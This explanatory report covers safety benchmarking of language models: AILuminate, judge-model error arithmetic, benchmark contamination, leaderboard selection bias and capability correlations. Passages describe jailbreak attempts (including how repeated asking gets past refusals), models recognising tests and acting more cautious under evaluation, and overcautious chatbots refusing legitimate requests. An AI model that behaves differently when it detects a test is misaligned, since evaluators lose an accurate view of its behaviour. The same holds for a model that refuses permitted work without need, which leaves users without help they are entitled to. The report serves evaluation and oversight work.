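A small company that fine-tunes a model can test its version on a shared benchmark, using questions and software that others have built. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark in enough detail to follow a test from start to finish. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, runs the benchmark and usually writes its name as AILuminate.

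### One company's test, step by step

The company with the insurance chatbot starts by choosing a hazard. AILuminate covers twelve, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, defamation and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The company worries most about customers who want help with fraud, which AILuminate classes as nonviolent crime.

The company might also pick the specialised advice category, which includes financial and legal questions. The grader for that category checks whether advice comes with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, but not whether the advice is right. A chatbot that misstates what a policy covers could therefore pass by adding a disclaimer, so the company would have to write its own test for accuracy.

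Next, an engineer loads the prompts, the written requests that make up the test. The benchmark has 1,000 practice prompts for each hazard. Some imitate a user who bluntly asks for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates a skilled attacker who adjusts each request after seeing the previous answer.

The harness then sends each prompt to the chatbot, saves the answer, passes both to a judge model and records the verdict. MLCommons publishes its harness, ModelBench, for anyone to use. The engineer should connect it to the finished chatbot, with the company's instructions, documents and filters in place. MLCommons treats a graded model as untested once somebody gives it a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company writes for a model), so the company can't advertise the grade of the model it started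 from.

The engineer should read some of the answers before looking at any score. For *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran some published tests and found that the official answers from Pythia, an open model, on a reasoning test were blank and had scored zero. In their own run, the model produced text and scored slightly above zero. On a refusal test, the same fault could make a model look perfectly safe, because a blank answer contains nothing harmful.

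Members of MLCommons wrote in a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article that good human ratings often cost tens of dollars per answer. At $20 each, 1,000 ratings would cost $20,000. AILuminate therefore uses models to grade the answers. It uses several that work like a jury, partly because a single judge might favour models from its own developer. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers that three people had each labelled as acceptable or not, using the majority label.

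MLCommons keeps the exact judges secret. If a developer had them, it could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. A company that runs the practice prompts itself needs a different judge, such as a publicly available guard model trained to recognise harmful text.

### How much a score reveals

Suppose the judge marks 30 of the 1,000 answers as unsafe. The rate is 3%, but another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method (which works well for rare events), runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the company had used only 100 prompts and found three unsafe answers, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would run from about 1.0% to 8.5%.

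Developers who relied on AILuminate's public prompts in early 2025 were in roughly the second position. MLCommons had published only a tenth of the practice set, about 100 prompts per hazard if spread evenly, and supplied the rest on request. It now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

Judge models also make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot's true rate is 3%, and the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Of 1,000 answers, 30 are unsafe and the judge catches 27 of them. It also flags about 19 of the 970 safe answers. The company therefore sees about 46 unsafe answers, a rate of 4.6%, and roughly two in five of them are false alarms. If *r* is the true rate, *m* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then:

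observed rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

False alarms have a large effect because nearly all the answers are safe. With this judge, even a perfectly safe chatbot would score about 2%. The company can estimate the true rate as (observed rate − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). If the judge had flagged 30 answers instead of 46, the estimate would be 1.1%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 2.6%. The company rarely knows *m* and *f* exactly, so the real uncertainty is greater.

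False alarms are easy to correct by hand. An employee could read the 46 flagged answers in an hour or two and discard the harmless ones. Missed unsafe answers are much harder to find. In this example, three of the 954 answers that passed are unsafe, and someone who read 100 of the 954 at random would have about a 70% chance of missing all three.

MLCommons designed its judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and accepted many false alarms in return. Ghosh and colleagues think the judges' errors are the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores.

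The last step is to compare the rate with that of a reference model. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores, so at least two models of that size always earn a grade of Good or better. Many small developers could run such models. The table shows the grades, using an invented reference model that gives 15 unsafe answers in 1,000.

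| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers are unsafe | 0 or 1 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 2 to 7 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate | 8 to 22 |
| Fair | At least one and a half times the reference rate, but less than three times | 23 to 44 |
| Poor | Three times the reference rate or more | 45 or more |

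With 30 unsafe answers, the insurance chatbot gets a Fair. But its interval runs from 21 to 43 unsafe answers, so its true grade could be Good. If the test had covered only 100 answers and three were unsafe, its true grade could be anything from Good to Poor.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less for grades than for scores, because the same judges score the reference model. This is only partly true, because false alarms add almost the same amount to both models' scores and so make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rates are 3% for the chatbot and 1.5% for the reference, which should give the chatbot a grade of Fair. With the error-prone judge from the earlier example, the observed rates are 4.6% and 3.3%. The chatbot's rate is now only 1.4 times the reference rate instead of twice, and its grade becomes Good.

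For a company that fine-tunes a model, the most useful comparison is often with the original model. Suppose the original gives 20 unsafe answers to the 1,000 prompts and the fine-tuned version gives 30. If the company treats these as two unrelated samples, the increase of one percentage point has a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance. But both models answered the same prompts. If the fine-tuned model also gave unsafe answers to the 20 prompts that the original failed, only ten results changed, all for the worse. The interval then narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 points, which is good evidence that fine-tuning made the model somewhat less safe. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of paired comparison, which needs no extra prompts.

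### What the main shared resources supply

Britain's AI Security Institute provides Inspect, free software that can run almost any kind of test, including tests of agents that use tools. The tests in the Inspect Evals collection run on Inspect and fall into nine categories, including cybersecurity and safeguards. One of these tests, AgentHarm, checks whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.

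Volunteers write many of these tests. Groups of five to ten engineers, each with one manager, spend five weeks turning published papers into working software. Reviewers read the records of each new test to make sure that a person or a leading model can complete its tasks, because a broken tool could otherwise make every model look harmless.

Abbas and colleagues chose to run models without special elicitation, which keeps comparisons consistent but may understate a dangerous ability. They also warn that a mistake in a shared library can spread to everyone who uses it.

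AILuminate offers an official grade as well as practice material. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts, and MLCommons (2025) says that the developers of the models it tested did not know the prompts in advance or have access to the judges. A developer that wants its own system tested can enquire through an online form. For the first round of results, MLCommons chose models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, and let companies that had sponsored the benchmark include theirs, so a twenty-person company was unlikely to be included.

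The benchmark has since grown into a family that also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. This addition is important because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading models earned Good or Very Good ratings on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons doesn't name the models in its draft jailbreak results, so companies can't use them to choose between models.

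Singapore's AI Verify Foundation helped develop AILuminate and also offers Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming. It suits a company that wants to run standard questions first and then try its own attacks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes the foundation as a non-profit that belongs to IMDA, the Singaporean government's agency for digital industries.

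Every Eval Ever provides a common format for test results and a public database, but doesn't run tests itself. The format is useful because the same test can give very different scores when different people run it. Researchers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for one version of Meta's LLaMA model on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, because they used different harnesses (the software that runs the test).

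A record in the common format lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and how they calculated the score. It can also include every individual answer. Free converters translate results from Inspect and two other widely used harnesses into this format. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

A small developer could look up its starting model in the database before paying to test it, though it wouldn't find its own fine-tuned version. It might also struggle to repeat a test, because 98% of the entries don't record which service or computer system ran the model. Batzner and colleagues allow incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

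It is hard to tell from public figures how many small developers use these resources. MLCommons reports that it has benchmarked 109 models, but not how many came from small companies. In the Every Eval Ever database, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. But the 25 most popular models account for only about a quarter of the results, so people also test thousands of lesser-known models, though the testers may be outside researchers rather than the models' developers.

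Nearly all of these resources are software and questions. A developer that downloads them still has to provide the computing power and an engineer to run them. A full testbed also supplies the computing power and usually the staff, which is why testbeds tend to belong to a host company or a government.

### Four ways to share a test

The maker of a benchmark has to decide who may see the questions. Some makers publish everything, even on dangerous subjects. *SoSBench* (2025), for example, is a public test of whether models refuse hazardous requests in six scientific fields. Others give the questions only to people they have vetted. MLCommons did this fairly informally, giving out most of its practice prompts on request. A host can also keep the questions and run the test itself, and governments can run tests that nobody else sees.

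| Who holds the questions | Example | Advantage for a small developer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | *SoSBench* | Can run the test today and study every failure | The questions can end up in training data |
| Vetted users | Most AILuminate practice prompts in early 2025 | Can still study every failure | Approval takes time, and any user could leak the questions |
| A host | DualChem, AILuminate's official test | Gets a result that customers have more reason to trust | Sees few details of what went wrong, and needs the host to agree |
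| A government body | AISI's simulated network attack | Benefits from secret information and specialist staff | Governments mostly choose leading models |

DualChem, which Scale AI announced in October 2026, is an example of the host's version. Scale built it with CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts chose the 600 chemistry questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous on purpose. The same process might produce a useful material or a harmful one, so a model can't simply refuse anything that mentions poison.

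Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. A high score is a safety concern because it means the model could give a novice more help. The results on judgement were more worrying, because models often recognised that a question had a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

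Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the company keeps the questions private so that models can't have seen them before. His explanation was about accurate scores, and he didn't mention the risk that criminals might learn from the questions.

Questions are hard to keep private when a host tests a closed model through the developer's interface, because every question passes through the developer's computers and the developer could save them for training. With an open-weight model, the host can download the model and run it on its own machines, so the questions stay there. It is therefore easier to keep questions private when testing small developers that publish their weights than when testing the largest laboratories.

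Small developers may still have trouble getting their models tested. DualChem grew out of the 2025 partnership in which Scale AI offered testing to developers of any size. Scale argued at the time that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing centres, which would be expensive and probably couldn't keep up with demand. That is a fair point, but Scale hopes to build more such tests. The DualChem results cover leading models, and Fenkell presented the benchmark mainly as a tool for government. A small developer with a chemistry model would still need Scale or the government to take an interest in it.

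### Why the most serious tests often stay private

A refusal test on a dangerous subject can be fairly safe to publish because it needs only the requests, and a criminal learns little from reading "How do I make a nerve agent?" The judge only has to recognise whether an answer gives real help.

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually needs correct answers as well as questions. If a test asks a model why an attempt to grow a virus failed, the answer key has to contain the solution, so someone who reads enough of these questions and answers has a troubleshooting guide.

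A developer with bad intentions could also use a published test as a target, changing its model until the score goes up. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that people could use evaluation software in this way to make models more harmful.

These reasons don't apply equally to every subject. Hacking competitions have long published their puzzles, so Cybench and similar tests can be open, and a small developer can use them to get a rough idea of its model's hacking skill. In biology and chemistry, there are public refusal tests like SoSBench and multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge like WMDP, which Scale helped to create. But a model can know the facts in a multiple-choice test without being much use to someone in a laboratory, and the tests that come closest to measuring practical help tend to be private.

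The insurance company can ignore most of this. But a start-up that fine-tunes a strong open-weight model on thousands of virology papers can test for free whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, while it has no easy way to test how much the model could help someone who gets past the refusals. The second test matters most for this start-up, because users of open weights can remove the refusals themselves.

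Developers working in languages other than English have even fewer public tests to choose from. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that public tests for advanced hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. The forum warns that a model that behaves safely in English may not when an attacker writes in another language.

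A host or government could narrow the gap without publishing anything dangerous by running the private test on a small developer's model and reporting only a grade and general advice. Someone would have to pay for the specialists' time, and a developer that hadn't yet published its weights would have to trust the host with its model.

### What shared tools leave to the developer

To judge whether its chatbot is safe enough, the insurance company has to estimate how many harmful requests the chatbot will get and how much damage each answer could do, because AILuminate can't provide either number. A 3% failure rate means about one harmful answer every three months if the chatbot gets ten requests a month for help with fraud, but 300 a month if it gets 10,000. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a determined attacker would also succeed far more often than one would expect from the benchmark.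 In an early study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvements.

If the company decides that 3% is too high, it could add a guard model that blocks harmful requests, mix examples of refusals into the chatbot's training data, or go back to the original model. Each fix can make the chatbot worse at its job. For example, an overcautious chatbot would refuse to tell an honest customer what counts as insurance fraud.

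Some newer tools do help with fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia released on GitHub on 1 December 2026. It combines tests with extra training meant to correct the weaknesses they find. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses the same list of risks for a safety index that tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so overcautious models don't automatically look best. Model Risk Bench is very new, and Nvidia benefits when companies feel comfortable using open-weight models, so it would be worth waiting for independent results.

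The company shouldn't test any fix only on the prompts it used to find the problem. If it trains the chatbot to refuse the 30 requests it answered badly, the chatbot will probably pass all 30 next time but may still fail on new ones. The company could avoid this by dividing the 1,000 prompts in half at the start, using 500 to find and fix problems and keeping the other 500 for a final check. MLCommons has separate practice and official prompts for much the same reason.

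Tests also need maintenance. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about leading models. The models' recent gains were mostly on the harder tasks, which researchers also consider the most relevant to real danger. Older tasks may still be useful for testing a weaker model, but its developer needs someone to tell it which ones.

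MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into its official test, and it requires developers to label results from outdated versions as obsolete. Inspect Evals has to repeat some of its manual checks whenever someone updates a test. AISI paid for developing and maintaining the Inspect Evals library, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. If that money ran out, small developers could still download the tests, but they might have to do their own repairs.

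## Whether benchmark scores measure safety

A company can run a safety benchmark correctly and still learn little about safety, because the score may mostly reflect how capable its model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens and uses its title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

### How to tell whether a safety test tracks capability

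Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 scores to one capability score per model. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. It works well if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine and common sense. Here the weighted sum accounted for about 71% of the variation. Llama-3 70B got a capability score of 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

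Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how similar the two rankings were. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a safety test ranks five models in order of capability, except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four models have each moved one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

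The table shows some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
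| Three jailbreak tests | Still refuses harmful requests during jailbreak attempts | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge that is useful for weapons and hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks in the same data had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at least as closely as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely correlated with capability.

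Sometimes the scoring formula itself links a safety score to accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better score. Rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a formula that measures only calibration error.

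A safety property can matter even if scores on it correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a test can capture a real safety property and still track capability. They argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as models get more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. That is sensible advice for someone awarding research grants, but it is less useful to an insurer choosing a chatbot today, because a false answer about a policy harms the customer whether the cause is a weak model or a careless developer.

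The correlations also come from comparing different models, so they don't show what a change in one model's score means. If fine-tuning lowers a chatbot's TruthfulQA score but leaves its general ability unchanged, the company has learned something about the effect of the fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will keep to such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

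The models in *Safetywashing* are far weaker than current ones. The closest study to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models, 26 of them released after October 2024, on 56 benchmarks. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly.

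Safety tests often disagreed about how to rank models. Rankings from tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for older and newer models separately, so the problem persists in the models of 2024.

One of the clearest cases is BBQ, a bias benchmark. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. When companies release a model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

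They also found that tests graded by a judge model tended to rank models similarly, even when the tests were supposed to measure different things. Two safety tests can therefore agree partly because they share a grading method.

The first step of the *Safetywashing* method still works on a much larger group of models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explains 79% of the variation in scores across 421 models. It warns that separate abilities that improve together would fit this pattern equally well, so "capability" may not be a single thing either.

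Safety benchmarks measure more than one trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model's strictness was almost unrelated to its truthfulness. Models that did well on SORRY-Bench also did well on HarmBench, another refusal test (a correlation of 0.89), but models that did well on either tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

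A developer can raise its scores on several refusal tests by making its chatbot more cautious about all requests. Customers who see only those scores would think the chatbot had become much safer, even though much of the change is that it refuses more legitimate requests.

### What a bad score means for a weaker model

A small developer's model will usually do worse than a leading model on TruthfulQA or ETHICS, even if its developer took just as much care. It is fairer to compare each model with others of similar capability. Suppose models about as capable as the insurance chatbot average 55 on a truthfulness test, and models about as capable as the leading ones average 85. If the chatbot scores 60 and a leading model scores 80, the chatbot is five points better than expected and the leading model is five points worse. A customer who needs true answers should still choose the leading model,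 but the small developer probably did more to make its model truthful.

Low capability is a poor explanation for a bad score on a jailbreak test, because more capable models did no better on those tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found much the same with models from 2024 and 2025. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. In a larger group of 41 models, the correlation with jailbreak resistance was 0.34, which is still fairly low.

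Some tests make a weak model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored safest at 0.89, against 0.60 for the far more capable GPT-4.1. AgentHarm's main score counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to finish the task. A small developer with a good score should check how often its model refused. If the model mostly tried and failed, the score will probably get worse when the developer moves to a stronger model.

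The same Llama model did terribly on R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. It recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's main score barely punishes this. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

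F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

A program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because about 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Correlations based on only a few models are unreliable. Wang and colleagues' first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are still a small sample. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 26 models has a standard error of about 0.2, so the figures of around 0.8 are unlikely to be chance, but the −0.28 for one of the jailbreak tests could easily be.

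### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

A test that is independent of capability can still miss most of what makes a model dangerous. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and compared them with how engineers measure risk. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
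|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges some uncertainty in its results | 198 | 94% |
| Tests only for known risks, in ways chosen beforehand | 170 | 81% |
| Scores answers mainly as pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single questions instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| States its blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

Another 33 benchmarks look for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, for example by using a program to generate attacks. Only two look for risks that nobody had thought of.

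Pass-or-fail scoring counts a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others mostly rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model.

Most of the benchmarks behind the 94% figure for uncertainty only include a disclaimer. Those that go further focus on the labels. Several people or judge models vote on whether an answer is harmful, and the makers report how often the voters agreed. Agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but the voters could all make the same mistake.

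Engineers also ask how often a failure will come up in practice. To estimate this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% were hateful or toxic. At those rates, the model would fail on roughly 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones per million requests of all kinds. Failures on hateful or toxic requests would therefore come up about six times as often in use, although the failure rate on the test was only about twice as high. One bad answer about self-harm may still do far more damage than one hateful remark, so a company would also have to weigh severity.

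They also turn a benchmark score into money, for a platform with about 3.6 million queries a year:

- about 1% of queries try to get around the safeguards, which they use as a stand-in for attempts to obtain copyrighted text
- the model fails on 0.6% of such attempts
- about 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim
- a claim costs $31,591 on average

The product is roughly $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, and several of the inputs are little better than guesses. But a small company could do the same calculation with its own numbers to find out whether a failure rate below 1% is worth worrying about.

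### Contamination and training to the test

Contamination can distort a benchmark score without anyone cheating, because the web text a developer uses to train a model may include a copy of the test or a paper that quotes it. Suppose a share *c* of the prompts was in the training data and the model learned to handle them all safely. If its true rate of unsafe answers is *r*, the measured rate will be *r*(1 − *c*). A model with a true rate of 4% that was trained on 60% of the prompts will have a measured rate of 1.6%, and will look safer than an uncontaminated model with a true rate of 2%. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, which is the easiest kind to contaminate.

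Training to the test is deliberate, but it isn't always dishonest. A company is cheating if it trains its chatbot on the test's own prompts, even if it doesn't realise it. Writing new examples of refusals on the same subjects is ordinary safety work, as long as the improvement carries over to requests that aren't in the test. The company may still neglect whatever the test leaves out, as the multitask problem predicts. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks and lists contamination and gaming among the recurring complaints. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing, more than most small developers could pay, to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

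Keeping the questions secret prevents most of this, so the scores stay meaningful for longer. But small developers then depend on a host to run the test, and outsiders can't check it. Wang and colleagues found the flaw in R-Judge because its records and scoring rule are public. Desai and colleagues could read BBQ's questions and see why a model that reasons poorly would get them wrong. If these tests had been secret, only their hosts could have found the problems, and they may not have looked carefully.

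Using both kinds of test, as AILuminate does with its practice and official prompts, also makes cheating easier to spot. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of 1,000 practice prompts and 3% of 1,000 official ones. The difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Unless the official prompts are harder, the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice prompts.

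Shorter tests might also help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its full score on several benchmarks. They propose this mainly to cut costs, which it does by 97% to 99%. A host that used this method with a secret test would reveal only a few questions to each developer, but the most informative questions would come up most often and so would leak first.

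### How a shared leaderboard can favour large developers

A leaderboard ranks many models on one test, and it can favour large developers even when its rules are the same for everyone. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It measures people's preferences rather than safety, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between its rankings and capability. But a safety leaderboard could also favour large developers.

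*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best score from several versions helps a developer even if the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on which visitors voted. A single version has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors above its true level. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On average, the best of ten scores 1.54 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 scores about 2 too high.

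The same thing can happen with a refusal test. Suppose a company makes ten versions of its chatbot, each of which gives unsafe answers 3% of the time, and tests each version on a different sample of 1,000 prompts. The standard error is about 5 answers in 1,000, so the best-scoring version will show about 22 unsafe answers instead of 30. With the invented reference model used earlier to explain AILuminate's grades, that difference is just enough to raise the grade from Fair to Good. The company can avoid this mistake by retesting that version on new prompts.

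Large developers also got more data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, or less than 0.4% each on average. The data shows what visitors ask and which answers they like, so it is very useful for training models to score well on the benchmark. In one of the paper's experiments, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its performance on Arena-style questions.

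LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that many of the paper's numbers were wrong, that any developer was welcome to submit more versions, and that it published a score only for the model a developer released. It also objected to simulations that treat all versions as equally good, since a developer that tests several may find a better one. Neither side was neutral, since some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

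LMArena is right that testing several versions can find a better model. If the versions differ in true quality by as much as their scores vary through luck, the best of ten will score about 2.2 standard errors above the average version, and half of that lead will reflect better quality. The other half will disappear if the leaderboard counts only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. LMArena's point about equal access is weaker, because a twenty-person company can't afford to make 27 versions even if it is allowed to submit them.

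### When a model recognises the test

A high score on a clean, well-designed test can still be worthless if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such behaviour from the pattern of a model's answers. Their method gives each model a level of strictness, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and a sharpness, *a*. Sharpness is how well the question separates strict models from lax ones. The chance of a safe answer is then:

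1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If two questions both have a sharpness of 1.5, a model with a strictness of 1 should answer safely 99% of the time on an easy one with a difficulty of −2, but only 5% of the time on a hard one with a difficulty of 3. The chance that it fails the easy question and passes the hard one is about 1 in 1,900. One such pair could be a fluke, but many of them suggest that the model isn't answering in its usual way.

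To test the idea, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction applied only to the type of harm a model usually handled worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The method caught at least 80% of these selective cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. When a model became more cautious about everything, its answers still formed a normal pattern, so the researchers could detect the change only by comparing them with its earlier results.

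A flag from this method is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently under test. If 5 models in 100 did, the method would catch about four of them and wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 95. The models used to try out the method were also following instructions, and a model that recognizes a test on its own may hide the difference better. Still, the check needs only the model's answers and published data about the questions, so a small developer or its customers could run it.

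Another approach is to make tests look more like ordinary use. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing questions from real conversations with chatbots. A company with even a few hundred users could build a small test from their messages, if it can protect their privacy. The model would have fewer clues that it was being tested, and the questions wouldn't already be on the web.

### Testing the model and testing the product

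Most published scores come from tests through a programming interface, which lets software send questions straight to a model. Most people instead use a chat page, where the company adds its own instructions and filters. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They asked 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench three times under each of four conditions, which gave 4,812 answers. In the table, a prompt is inconsistent if its three answers weren't all the same.

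| Benchmark and web search | Correct, interface | Correct, ChatGPT | Inconsistent, interface | Inconsistent, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

The gaps in accuracy between the interface and ChatGPT were small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. Web search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it lowered the interface's score enough that ChatGPT came out ahead. When both cited web pages for the same question, they rarely cited the same ones.

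These results cover one company's model on questions with a fixed list of answers, so they don't show how often either version would help a criminal. BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning, so a lower score with search on may mean that search distracted the model, not that it made the model more biased.

The model refused to answer only six times, across four questions, and it refused three of those questions in just one of three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Six refusals are little evidence about this model, but the arithmetic supports their argument. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer.

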